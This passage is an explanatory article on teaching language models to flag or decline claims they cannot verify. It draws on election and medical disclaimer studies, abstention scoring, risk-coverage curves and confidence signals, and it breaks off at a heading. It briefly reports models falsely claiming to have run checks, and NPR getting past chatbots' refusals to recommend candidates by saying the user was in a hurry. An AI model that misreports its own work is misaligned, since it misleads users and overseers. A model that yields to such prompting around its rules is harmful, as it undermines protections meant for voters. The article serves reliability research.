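# Training language models to recognize when a claim needs verification they cannot perform

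## Claims that need checking, and rules tied to topics

A language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Training on a very large body of writing adjusts billions of internal numbers until the predictions fit. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are language models with further training in holding a conversation. When a chatbot has only those internal numbers to work from, it answers from memory and has no source to check the answer against. Its answer can sound equally sure whether the training text stated the fact thousands of times or never stated it.

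A chatbot may give a filing deadline, a dose of medicine or the result of a software test in the same tone as the boiling point of water, which matters once somebody acts on the answer. Researchers are therefore trying to train models to notice which of their statements need a check that the models cannot make, and to tell the user.

A *claim* here is a single statement in a model's answer that can be true or false. One answer usually contains several. For example, an answer saying that registration closes on a certain Monday and that a student card counts as identification makes two claims, and one may be right and the other wrong. *Verification* means checking a claim against something outside the model's memory, such as a search, a calculation, a document or a person. A model that rereads its own answer and finds it plausible has not verified it. *Abstention* means declining to answer,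 for example by saying "I don't know".

A model does most of its verification with *tools*, outside programs it can call, such as a search engine, a calculator or a code runner. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public document on how its models should behave, describes how this works. A message in the conversation lists the available tools and how to call each one. The model writes a request to a tool, the program runs, and its result is added to the conversation as text the model can use in its answer.

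Models do not always use the tools they have. For *An update on our election safeguards* (2026), Anthropic put more than 600 questions about the US midterm elections to two of its models. Claude Opus 4.7 started a web search 92% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 95% of the time. Models can also give poor answers when they have web search. For *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) put voters' questions from ten US states to six models in June 2026, with web search switched on, and found 29% of the English answers incomplete, inaccurate or outdated. They chose the states partly because of recent changes to voting rules and lawsuits over them, so the national figure is probably lower.

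### Why a claim may be uncheckable from inside a conversation

A model's training data ends at a date called its knowledge cutoff, so it doesn't include later changes, such as a legislature's amendment to a voting law last month. De la Fuente and colleagues found that DeepSeek V4 Pro based a fifth of its English answers on past election cycles, even with search available.

Other facts are local or private. Few texts record a particular bakery's closing time, and a model's training text should not contain a stranger's medical file. A search may find the closing time, but only the patient or the clinic can confirm what the file says.

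A calculation may also be too hard for the model to do reliably. Without a calculator, a model predicts the digits of a long multiplication the same way it predicts words, and a wrong digit looks just like a right one. As models improve, they can reliably do harder calculations, but there is still a limit.

Sometimes a question leaves out information the model needs to answer it. For example, a parent may ask how much of a painkiller to give a child without stating the child's weight or the strength of the syrup. No database can supply those details, so the model has to ask for them or say what the dose depends on.

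Claims about the model's own actions are a stranger case. "I ran the test and it passed" describes something that either happened in this conversation or did not, and no web page can settle it. Only a record of the model's tool calls can, and a model with no code runner cannot have run anything. (Models do make false claims of having checked, a problem with its own literature.)

Whether a model can check a claim therefore depends on the conversation as well as the claim. The same model may be able to confirm a registration deadline in an app with web search but not in one without it, while the child's weight would be missing in both.

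### Uncertain, high in stakes, uncheckable

Three properties of a claim are easy to confuse. A claim is uncertain when the model has a real chance of being wrong about it. It is high-stakes when acting on it would do a lot of harm if it were wrong. It is uncheckable in a given conversation when the model has no way to confirm it there. Four examples show that a claim can have some of these properties without the others.

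| Claim | Uncertain from memory? | Harm if wrong | Checkable without tools? | Checkable with web search? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The capital of France | Hardly | Usually trivial | No | Yes |
| A state's voter registration deadline | Often | A lost vote | No | Yes, on the election office's site |
| A drug dose for a particular child | The general rule less so, the figure for this child very much | Possibly grave | No | Only in part, since the weight must come from the parent |
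| A shop's opening hours tonight | Yes | A wasted trip | No | Usually |

Without tools, the answer in the fourth column is the same for every row, so a model that attached "I could not verify this" to every claim it could not verify would attach it even to the one about Paris, and users would soon stop reading it. Warnings based on uncertainty alone would give the shop's hours as much weight as the voting deadline, or more. Warnings based on stakes alone would appear on every sentence about medicine, including those that any textbook confirms. The claims that most need a warning are uncertain, high-stakes and impossible for the model to verify. How to weigh these three properties depends on how much harm an error would do, which decision theory expresses as a number.

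### How topic rules work, and where they give way

Companies have mostly handled the problem with rules tied to topics, such as "if the question is about elections, point to an official source" or "if it is about health, add that you are not a doctor". The developer can build such a rule as separate software around the model, write it into the model's instructions, or train the model to follow it.

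Anthropic's election banner is part of the software around the model. When Claude.ai users ask about voter registration, polling locations, election dates or ballot information, the banner directs them to TurboVote, a nonpartisan service with current information. Because the banner doesn't depend on the model's self-knowledge, it works just as well when the model is confidently wrong. But this approach only covers topics that someone has thought of in advance. The election banner doesn't cover deadlines for appealing a parking fine or renewing a residence permit, which are just as changeable and local.

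A rule can also apply in one product and not in another. Software companies build their own applications on the same models through a developer interface (API). Anthropic's documentation page *System prompts* states that updates to the instructions in Anthropic's own apps "do not apply to the Claude API". The difference can greatly affect answers. In Proof News' *The Multiple Faces of Claude AI*, a reporter got three different answers from the same model, depending on how they accessed it.

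A dispute just before the US midterms of November 2026 involved both the developer interface and the accuracy of voting answers. McQue (2026), *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, reported for NPR that chatbots were getting voting facts wrong. The story drew on a test done for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good, which covered seven chatbots: ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two Google search features, AI Overviews and AI Mode. Gardner (2026), *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, by the nonprofit's founder, reports the results. In an October sample, 13.9% of answers on voting logistics were outdated or wrong on a stated fact, and 5.9% could mislead a voter into missing a deadline, going on the wrong day or skipping a required step. Claude was wrong or outdated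 in one voting answer in three, Copilot in one in four and ChatGPT in one in ten.

Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) summarizes the NPR story, which included the companies' replies. Anthropic's spokesperson said some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active because the researchers had worked partly through the developer interface. The nonprofit answered that it had checked Claude's responses through that interface against those on the web and found them comparable.

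Anthropic's explanation is plausible, since its documentation confirms that the two routes come with different instructions, but it explains the gap between companies less convincingly. De la Fuente and colleagues used a developer interface for both OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, and judged 89% of the English answers from GPT-5.5 accurate and complete, against 64% from Claude Sonnet 4.6. They also warn that such interfaces may lack election safeguards found in the consumer apps. If the missing safeguards did cause Claude's errors, people who use Claude through another company's app would be exposed to the same errors. The published error rates don't show how many of the wrong answers came with a warning to check, which matters a great deal here.

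Bot Mutiny also describes a smaller experiment in which NPR asked five chatbots whom to vote for. All five declined at first. NPR got around most of the refusals by telling the chatbots that the user was in a hurry, and after two or three prompts every one except Gemini had listed candidates to consider. A rule against recommending candidates differs from a warning about facts, but the experiment shows that a little prompting can be enough to get past a rule the model seemed to be following.

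### Medical disclaimers

Health is the other subject with a long history of standard warnings. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) measured how often models include them. They submitted 500 medical questions that people commonly type into search engines, each three times, to models released between 2022 and 2025. They counted a disclaimer only if the answer stated outright that the model was not a medical professional or not qualified to give medical advice, so a suggestion to see a doctor did not count. The share of answers with a disclaimer fell from 26.3% for the 2022 model to 12.4% for 2023 models, 7.5% for 2024 models and 0.97% for 2025 models.

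The decline is clear enough, but its estimated rate depends on very few models. GPT-3.5 Turbo was the only model from 2022, and Gemini 1.5 Flash accounts for most of the 2024 average because it included disclaimers in 57.2% of its answers. Sharma and colleagues report a similar fall for questions about medical images, from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025. The 2025 figure is hard to reconcile with their finding that Gemini 2.0 Flash still included disclaimers in 26% to 69% of its answers, depending on the type of image.

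Disclaimer rates varied by topic and were poorly matched to the harm a false claim could do. GPT-3.5 Turbo put a disclaimer on 80.7% of its answers about mental health but only 0.3% of those about medication safety and drug interactions, where a wrong dose can poison someone. Across all years and models, answers about medication had the lowest rate of the five categories, at 2.5%.

Later evidence doesn't clearly fit a steady decline. *Curbside Chatbots* (2026) examined 35,055 answers from 41 models to questions about mental health care. About 11% of the answers contained a disclaimer, with no clear pattern across model families or generations, though one model, Qwen 3.5 Plus, included a disclaimer in 91% of its answers. Advice to consult a professional was far more common, at 85%. It appeared in 95% of answers when the question came from a patient or caregiver and in 66% when the same case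 came from a clinician, so the models adjusted to who was asking. Because the two studies used different questions, the difference between 0.97% and 11% doesn't show that disclaimers became more common again.

Sharma and colleagues want a disclaimer in every medical answer, adapted to the severity of the case, and the adapting is the hard part. Zolfaghari (2026), in *Cross-Platform Evaluation of Large Language Model Safety in Pediatric Consultations*, gave three older open models fixed rules for answering anxious parents, including always recommending a pediatrician and sending emergencies to hospital. Depending on the model, 91% to 100% of the answers contained a referral. Zolfaghari also reports that no answer recognized an emergency, but this is doubtful because the count comes from keyword matching, and one model's average safety score is higher than its marks for everything else could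 add up to. Even without that result, the referrals are a problem, because parents can't use them to recognize an urgent case if nearly every answer includes one.

### What the laboratories ask of their models

Anthropic and OpenAI have both written general instructions about uncertainty alongside their topic rules. Anthropic places a text called a system prompt before each conversation in its own apps. Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), dated 1 September, tells the model that if it "cannot verify a URL, ID, specific figure, name, or fact", it should say so when stating it. If the model has no real basis for the detail, it should say it doesn't know "rather than guessing". For current events, it should give its latest information, note that this may be out of date and point to web search. The prompt also keeps a topic rule for legal and financial questions, which tells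 the model to note that it is not a lawyer or financial advisor.

The verification instruction applies to individual claims in any subject, so it is much closer than a banner or a disclaimer to a general sense of when a claim needs checking. Read literally, though, it covers even well-known facts such as the capital of France. It doesn't mention stakes, and another line of the prompt calls for brief caveats, so the model must work out which unverified facts need a caveat.

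OpenAI's *Model Spec* gives incorrect medication dosages as an example of an "execution error", in which the model understands the task but gets it wrong. It suggests reducing the harm by, among other things, expressing uncertainty and giving users the information they need to make their own decisions. The document also ranks instructions by authority. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, lists the rules in an early 2025 version, with "Express uncertainty" as a guideline and the rule against giving regulated advice, such as medical or legal advice, at the higher developer level. OpenAI says that context alone can override a guideline but only an explicit instruction can override a developer-level default, so in that version the rule on regulated advice was harder to override than the rule on expressing uncertainty.

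Neither document is evidence of how the models behave. OpenAI states that its production models do not yet fully reflect the *Model Spec*. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, March 2026) presents a set of tests to measure how well models follow the spec.

Even if a model learns a general sense of which claims need checking, there is a good argument for keeping the election banner, because an authoritative source exists and the banner does not depend on the model's judgment. The parking fine and the residence permit have no banner, so a general sense is the only protection there. Whether a model can acquire that sense depends on whether it has the information that separates its unreliable claims from its reliable ones, whether it uses that information when it writes an answer, and whether a habit learned on some subjects carries over to subjects the training did not cover.

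## When to answer, check, flag or decline

How sure a model should be before it answers depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do. A scoring rule makes this exact by giving a correct answer 1 point, declining 0 points and a wrong answer −L points, where L is the ratio of the loss from an error to the gain from a correct answer. If acting on a false claim does twenty times as much harm as acting on a true one does good, L is 20.

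Let p be the probability that the answer is right. Answering earns 1 point with probability p and loses L points with probability 1 − p, so its expected score (the average over many such questions) is p − L(1 − p). Declining always earns 0. Answering is the better choice when the expected score is above zero, which happens when

p > L/(1 + L).

The right-hand side is the threshold, t. A loss of 1 puts it at 0.5, a loss of 3 at 0.75, a loss of 9 at 0.9 and a loss of 20 at about 0.95. Anyone who starts from a threshold can find the matching loss with L = t/(1 − t). (At a threshold of 0.75, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, print a penalty of 2, but their own formula gives 3.)

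C. K. Chow derived this rule in papers of 1957 and 1970 on pattern recognition, where a machine reading characters could reject a doubtful one instead of naming it. According to *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019), the 1957 paper covered both a fixed penalty for each rejection and a cap on the share of inputs the machine may reject. If the penalty is 1 for an error and d for a rejection, the machine should reject whenever the chance of an error exceeds d. This is the same rule, with d equal to 1 − t. The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) adds that the penalty for a rejection must be larger than that for a correct answer and smaller than that for a wrong one, because otherwise the machine would do best to reject everything or nothing.

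Researchers write the rule on different scales, so their scores can look further apart than they are.

| Scale | Correct | Declined | Wrong | Expected gain from answering instead of declining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty for errors | 1 | 0 | −t/(1 − t) | (p − t)/(1 − t) |
| Credit for declining | 1 | t | 0 | p − t |
| Credit, shifted so that declining earns 0 | 1 − t | 0 | −t | p − t |

On every scale, the gain from answering is positive exactly when p exceeds t. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses the scale in the bottom row. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, reports results on the other two scales because, when declining earns credit, the possible gain from answering shrinks as t grows. At a threshold of 0.9, an answer certain to be correct gains one point over declining on the penalty scale and a tenth of a point on the credit scale.

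Moon also points out that if a model follows the rule and its beliefs don't change with the threshold, it cannot answer a larger share of questions when the threshold rises. Nor can it answer a question that it declined at a lower threshold. A researcher can test for both patterns without knowing p.

### Grading that rewards guessing

Ordinary accuracy grading gives zero points for both a wrong answer and "I don't know". L and the threshold are then both 0, so a guess never scores worse than declining, and it scores better on average if it has any chance of being right. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten popular language model tests graded answers only as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit.

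Grading on accuracy alone can rank a less reliable model first. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, give an example from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost all of them and got more than three quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini declined far more often and made many fewer errors, yet o4-mini scored slightly higher on accuracy. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in the question so that a model can adjust to it.

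Exams for people have long used the same kind of penalty. The SAT, an American college entrance test, used to deduct a quarter of a point for a wrong answer to a question with five choices. With L at 0.25, the threshold is 0.2, which equals the chance that a blind guess is right, so students gained from guessing only if they could rule out at least one choice.

### Risk and coverage

Evaluators can also leave L unspecified and report how the error rate changes as the model declines more questions. *Selective prediction* means answering only the questions the model is more likely to get right. *Coverage* is the share of questions the model answers, and *risk* is the share of those answers that are wrong.

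Suppose a model gives a confidence for each of ten answers, and a grader then marks the answers. The table lists them from most to least confident. Each row gives the coverage and risk that result if the model answers that row's question and all those above it, and declines the rest.

| Confidence | Answer | Coverage | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | Right | 10% | 0% |
| 0.97 | Right | 20% | 0% |
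| 0.96 | Right | 30% | 0% |
| 0.93 | Right | 40% | 0% |
| 0.88 | Wrong | 50% | 20% |
| 0.85 | Right | 60% | 16.7% |
| 0.80 | Right | 70% | 14.3% |
| 0.70 | Wrong | 80% | 25% |
| 0.60 | Right | 90% | 22.2% |
| 0.40 | Wrong | 100% | 30% |

Plotting risk against coverage gives the *risk-coverage curve*. The area under the curve summarizes it in one number, and lower is better. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) interprets the area as the expected risk at a randomly chosen coverage. For the ten questions, the area is the average of the last column, 0.128. If the confidences put the answers in random order, the expected risk would be 30% at every coverage and the area would be 0.3, which is the baseline in *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026). A perfect order, with the three wrong answers at the bottom, would reduce the area to 0.065.

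The table also shows why a fair comparison of two methods needs *matched coverage*, meaning that both answer the same share of questions. Here, the same model with the same confidences makes no errors when the threshold is set so that it answers four questions, and one error when the threshold is set so that it answers seven.

The area depends only on the order of the confidences. Halving every confidence in the table would not change the curve, but at a threshold of 0.5 the model would then decline all ten questions. Franc and colleagues prove that the best strategy is to answer the safest questions first and stop at a cutoff, whether the goal is to minimize total loss, to answer as much as possible within a limit on risk, or to keep risk low at a required coverage. A score that orders the questions correctly is enough for this if the developer can set the cutoff using questions with known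 answers. Taking the cutoff directly from L/(1 + L) also requires *calibration*, meaning that answers given with 90% confidence are right about 90% of the time.

One confident error can distort the area. Moving the wrong answer in fifth place to the top of the table raises the area to 0.337, worse than a random order, although right answers still outrank wrong ones in 13 of the 21 possible pairs. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) criticizes the measure for this and proposes counting errors as a share of all questions, including the declined ones. The same move then raises the area from 0.10 to 0.14, still below the 0.165 expected from a random order. This version is a better measure of ordering, but the original's heavy penalty for the most confident errors may be useful where errors are dangerous.

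### When the probability is only an estimate

Chow's rule is optimal if p is the true probability, but a model has only an estimate of p. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* notes that the scoring rule provides an incentive but not the model's real chance of success. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that a single threshold no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the estimates are inaccurate, and recommends a separate threshold for each class of data.

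The estimate is harder to get for free text. A program that sorts pictures into ten categories can spread its probability over the ten, but a written answer has no fixed list of alternatives. Sarkar, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *Leveraging Data to Say No* that this often makes calibrated probabilities impossible to obtain. They were writing about image captions, but a chatbot's answers are just as open-ended.

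A poor estimate does more damage when stakes are high. Deciding on the wrong side of the threshold lowers the expected score by (1 + L) times the distance between p and t. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) uses this formula with the model's stated confidence in place of p. Answering when p is five percentage points below t loses 0.1 points if L is 1, and 1.05 points if L is 20.

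A threshold that works on average can also fail when the questions change. In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) used a sample of questions with known answers to set one threshold for all questions, following a standard method for keeping risk within a fixed budget. When the mix of question groups changed, risk exceeded the budget in up to 47% of trials. Separate thresholds for groups of questions, sorted by subject and difficulty, prevented this for two of three small models on one multiple-choice test, but the share of questions answered fell by 22 to 37 percentage points. On a harder test, the models mostly declined everything. The method also needs labeled questions from each group.

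### Checking and flagging

Chow's machine could only answer or reject. A model with a search engine or a calculator can also check a claim. A model without such tools can leave the checking to the reader by adding a *verification flag*, a statement that it has not checked a given claim. Ideally, the flag includes what to check and where.

As an invented example, suppose a model is 90% sure of a voter registration deadline, and checking always produces the right date but loses 0.3 points for time and effort. Checking is then worth 1 − 0.3 = 0.7, whatever the penalty L for a wrong answer. Answering from memory is worth 0.9 − 0.1L. If L is 1, that comes to 0.8, so the model should answer from memory. If L is 20, it comes to −1.1, so the model should check, or decline if no check exists.

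In general, such a check beats answering from memory when (1 − p)(1 + L) is greater than the cost of the check. The left side is the chance of being wrong multiplied by the difference in value between a right and a wrong answer. With p at 0.9 and a cost of 0.3, checking is better once L exceeds 2. Answering still beats declining until L reaches 9, so a model limited to those two options would give many answers it ought to check.

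Now suppose only the reader can check. The reader of a flagged answer checks it with probability v and otherwise acts on it unchecked. Checking again subtracts 0.3 from the value. At L = 20, the flagged answer has an expected value of 0.7v − 1.1(1 − v), or 1.8v − 1.1, which is better than declining only if v is above about 0.61. The next table assumes that half of readers check.

| Loss from an error (L) | Answer plainly | Model checks | Flag, half of readers check | Decline | Best if only the reader can check |
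|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.75 | 0 | Answer plainly |
| 5 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.55 | 0 | Flag |
| 20 | −1.1 | 0.7 | −0.2 | 0 | Decline |
| 100 | −9.1 | 0.7 | −4.2 | 0 | Decline |

Flagging a claim is most useful when L is between 2 and 9, where it beats both answering plainly and declining as long as any readers check. Above 9, flagging beats declining only if enough readers check, and the share needed rises with L, reaching about 93% at L = 100. For the most serious claims, a model that can't check a figure may do better to leave it out and say where to find it.

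Flagging trivial claims can make a flagged answer about the voting deadline do more harm than good. If readers who see a flag on every answer check 50% of the time instead of 70%, the value of a flagged answer at L = 20 falls from 0.16 to −0.2.

Real checks are imperfect. De la Fuente and colleagues found many faulty election answers even with web search on. If a check leaves the model 95% sure and L is 20, checking and then answering is worth −0.35, less than declining at once. The model would have to be about 96.7% sure after the check to break even. It can decline after an inconclusive check, but that is also worth less than declining at once, because the check took effort and produced no answer.

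Declining does not always score zero, either. If it leaves a parent guessing at a dose, it may do harm. If that harm counts as a loss of 2 points, the threshold at L = 20 drops from 0.95 to 0.86, so giving an answer that is 90% likely to be right becomes better than declining. *Knowing When to Quit* (Davidov, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) gives declining a positive value, because a person or a stronger model may take over the question. Its method estimates the chance of success while a model is still writing its reasoning and stops the model when that chance falls below the value of handing over. On hard mathematics problems, the small model Phi-3 was right 16% of the time when it always answered. When the method stopped 90% of its attempts, 64% of the remaining answers were right, compared with 34% for the baseline methods.

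The model rarely has enough information to determine L, either. The question about the deadline may not indicate whether the user is curious or is about to miss an election. If L is 1 for 95% of users and 100 for the other 5%, the average is 5.95, and the few users with a lot to lose account for most of it. That is high enough to justify a flag even though nearly everyone asking has little at stake. The illustration also treats v as fixed, but a flag that names the right office and links to its page would probably make checking easier and persuade more readers to do it.

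### Stakes and assertion

Under Chow's rule, evidence determines p, and stakes determine only the threshold. Philosophers disagree about whether knowledge is also independent of stakes. If higher stakes can cause a speaker to lose knowledge, they may change what the speaker can properly assert as well as what it is sensible to do.

Keith DeRose's *Contextualism and Knowledge Attributions* (1992) introduced the standard example. A couple driving home on a Friday want to deposit their paychecks, but the lines at the bank are long. The husband was there on a Saturday two weeks ago, so he says he knows the bank will be open tomorrow. Now suppose that a large and important check will bounce unless the money is in their account by Monday, and his wife points out that banks do change their hours. He has the same memory and is just as confident, but he says he doesn't know and had better go in and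 make sure. Both replies sound right. DeRose argues that the standard for "know" is higher in the more serious conversation, much as the standard for "tall" is higher when people are talking about basketball players.

Jason Stanley argues in *Knowledge and Practical Interests* (2005) that the stakes can affect knowledge itself. On his view, a person with a lot riding on the bank's hours can fail to know them, even though someone with the same evidence and nothing to lose does. This can be true even if the first person is unaware of the stakes.

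Jeremy Fantl and Matthew McGrath reach a similar conclusion in a 2002 article and in *Knowledge in an Uncertain World* (2009). They argue that if you know something, you are justified in relying on it when deciding what to do. The husband isn't justified in relying on the bank being open when the check could bounce, so he doesn't know that it will be open. He did know on the same evidence when little was at stake, so the stakes must have made the difference. The argument assumes that people can know things they are less than certain of. It then applies to any such claim, because the threshold formula implies that for any p below 1, some loss is large enough to make acting on the claim a bad bet.

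Timothy Williamson's *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000) connects knowledge to speech through the rule that one should assert only what one knows. As evidence, Williamson notes that "It is raining, but I don't know that it is" sounds odd, and that "How do you know?" is a fair challenge to almost any statement. It also seems wrong to tell a friend flatly that a lottery ticket has lost before the result is out, even at odds of a million to one. If that is right, a high p alone doesn't justify a flat statement, and Chow's rule is incomplete. Combined with Stanley's view or Fantl and McGrath's, Williamson's rule implies that a sentence can become improper to assert as the stakes rise.

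The traditional reply is that whether someone knows something depends only on evidence and other factors bearing on whether it is true. The husband still knows that the bank will be open, even though it would be reckless to rely on that. Jessica Brown (2008) describes a surgeon who has spent the morning with a patient and knows which kidney to remove, but should still check the records before operating. Defenders of this reply have to give up the principle that knowledge is always enough for action, and the surgeon case makes that easier to accept. They also have to explain why the husband's "I don't know" sounds right. Patrick Rysiew (2001) suggests that saying "I know" would wrongly convey that no check was needed. Williamson (2005) suggests that high stakes call for knowing that one knows.

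Surveys of ordinary speakers only weakly support the idea that stakes affect knowledge. Ángel Pinillos (2012) found that people said a student had to proofread an essay more times to know it had no typos when a good grade mattered more. But Wesley Buckwalter and Jonathan Schaffer (2015) found a similar pattern when they replaced "knows" with "believes" or even "hopes", which suggests that people were saying how many times the student ought to proofread. David Rose and colleagues (2019) tested a version of the bank case in many countries and found that stakes had no effect on whether people said the character in the husband's role knew.

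Everyone in this debate agrees that the husband should go into the bank. For a language model, the views differ in practice over when it may say plainly, "Registration closes on October 5". If knowledge depends only on evidence, a model with good enough evidence may assert this to anyone, and the stakes affect only whether it should add advice to check. On Stanley's view, whether the assertion is proper may depend on what the user has at stake, which the model often can't see. The model can avoid most of this difficulty by saying, "I think it closes on October 5, but I haven't checked". This does not flatly assert the date, so Williamson's rule requires only that the model know what it thinks and that it has not checked.

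## What a model can tell about its own knowledge

A developer needs an estimate of p, the probability that an answer is right, to compare with a threshold. A *confidence signal* is any number, read from the model or stated in its output, that serves as that estimate. Most research uses one of five signals.

| Signal | What goes in | What comes out | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer probability | The question and the model's answer | The probability the model gave to those words | None |
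| P(True) | The question, the answer and a request to judge it | The probability the model gives to "True" | One more short run |
| P(IK), for "I know" | The question alone | The estimated chance that the model will answer correctly | Extra training |
| Semantic entropy | Several answers to the same question | How much their meanings differ | Several more runs |
| Probe | The model's internal activations | The estimated chance that the answer is right | Training a small classifier |

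Researchers usually grade a signal by its AUROC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect. In the earlier table of ten answers, right answers outrank wrong ones in 17 of 21 pairs, so the AUROC is 0.81. Like the risk-coverage curve, AUROC depends only on the order of the answers, so a signal can have a high AUROC and still be badly calibrated.

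### Answer probability

At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an answer gives the probability of the whole answer. If a model gives "October" a probability of 0.9 and then gives "5" a probability of 0.5, the answer "October 5" has a probability of 0.45.

The probability a model assigns to an answer measures how likely the model is to write those words, which is not quite the same as how likely the answer is to be true. A model may split its probability between "Washington" and "George Washington", so each looks doubtful even though they are the same answer. Multiple-choice questions avoid this problem because the model only has to pick a letter. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) found that Anthropic's largest models of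 the time were well calibrated on a wide range of questions in this format.

Answer probability often needs correcting before a developer can set a threshold on it. *The ACUTE Protocol* (Subramani, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. It scored each confidence measure on a scale where 1 means trusting every right answer and no wrong one. At the high thresholds that suit risky tasks, raw answer probability scored 0.54. Recalibrating it raised the score to 0.74, and a classifier that read the models' activations reached 0.80. Most of the improvement was therefore possible without access to the activations.

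### P(True) and P(IK)

Kadavath and colleagues also developed the two self-assessment signals. For P(True), the model first answers a question. A second prompt shows it the question and its answer and asks whether the answer is (A) True or (B) False. P(True) is the probability the model assigns to "(A)".

They tested this on trivia, arithmetic, programming, math word problems and LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. Without examples in the prompt, P(True) mostly stayed near 50% and was poorly calibrated. Adding twenty examples improved calibration. Showing the model five of its own attempts before asking about one of them also helped, though less for long answers than for short ones. With such help, answers that their largest model rated more than 50% likely to be true were right much more often than its answers overall.

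P(IK) is a model's estimate, made before it answers a question, of the probability that it knows the answer. To train a model to make this estimate, Kadavath and colleagues had it answer each trivia question 30 times and graded the results. A question it answered correctly 20 times went into the training data 20 times with the label "I know" and ten times with the label "I don't know". They added an output that gives a single number, P(IK), at the end of a question, and trained the model to make that number match the labels.

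On new trivia questions, P(IK) was well calibrated. On other tasks its AUROC varied widely, as these results for the largest model show.

| Task | AUROC after training on trivia only | AUROC after training on four kinds of task |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| Python programming | 0.687 | 0.881 |
| Last word of a passage | 0.606 | 0.853 |
| Math word problems (in neither training set) | 0.624 | 0.752 |

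Calibration transferred to new tasks less well than ranking did. After training on trivia alone, P(IK) was usually too low on the other tasks, and on LAMBADA it was low for nearly every question. More varied training improved the ranking of the math word problems but made the model overconfident about them. A threshold of L/(1 + L) would have led to poor decisions in both cases, even where the ranking was useful.

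P(IK) might also reflect how hard a question is for any model instead of what this model knows. To test this, Kadavath and colleagues compared two models of similar ability with different training data. Each was slightly better at predicting its own success than the other's. P(IK) also rose when a relevant source text came before the question, as it should if it tracks whether the model has the information to answer.

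### Semantic entropy

Semantic entropy avoids the "Washington" problem by comparing what answers mean. *HalluScan* (2026) sets out the steps. The model answers the same question K times, with some randomness so that the answers can differ. A second model, trained to judge whether one sentence implies another, puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other. If p<sub>k</sub> is the share of answers in group k, then the semantic entropy is

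H = −Σ p<sub>k</sub> log p<sub>k</sub>.

This is zero when all the answers agree, and highest when no two do.

Suppose a model gives ten answers to a question about a voter registration deadline. Six mean October 5, three mean October 12 and one means October 26. Using natural logarithms, the entropy across these three meanings is 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90. The maximum for ten answers is 2.30, so the model favors October 5 but is far from certain. If the six matching answers came in three wordings, two of each, counting each wording as a different answer would raise the entropy to 1.56 and make the model look much less certain than it is.

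*Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) recounts how semantic entropy developed as a method. Farquhar and colleagues showed in 2024 that it detects confabulations, one type of false answer, and works on questions it has not been tuned for. Kossen and colleagues then reduced the computation it needs by training probes to estimate semantic entropy from the model's activations, so the model no longer has to generate the extra answers.

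### Probes

*Activations* are the numbers a model computes on the way from its input to its next word. To train a *probe* for correctness, researchers run a model on many questions with known answers, record its activations at a chosen layer and point in the text, and label each answer right or wrong. The probe is a small classifier that learns which patterns of activation go with right answers. A developer can set a cutoff on the probe's output to decide which answers to withhold, instead of training the model to abstain.

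A probe can predict whether a model will answer correctly before the model has written anything. *No Answer Needed* (Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues, 2025) trained probes on activations from the end of trivia questions, in models with 7 to 70 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). The probes predicted success on other sets of factual questions and outperformed the models' stated confidence. When a model replied "I don't know", its probe score tended to be low. The method resembles P(IK) but leaves the model itself unchanged.

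Simpler clues can explain much of a probe's success. For two math models, the probes in *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) scored about 0.84 on MATH, a set of competition problems. A classifier given only the words of the problem scored about 0.77, and one given only its length scored about 0.7. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), adding activations to features of the prompt improved accuracy in predicting correctness by about 3 percentage points or less, which was within the noise.

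*Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) measured how much a model's activations improve error detection over signals from its output alone. On multiple-choice questions, adding activations raised AUROC by 0.03 for a Qwen model and 0.06 for a Llama model. On a second task, where the output signals were already close to perfect, the gains were below 0.005.

A probe that mostly detects hard questions can still help decide when to warn a user, but it reveals less about whether a particular answer is right. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) found that activations early in a model's reasoning carry some information about the particular answer. They could separate right from wrong answers to the same question, which question difficulty cannot do, though they added little beyond difficulty in comparisons across different questions.

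### Whether models act on their confidence

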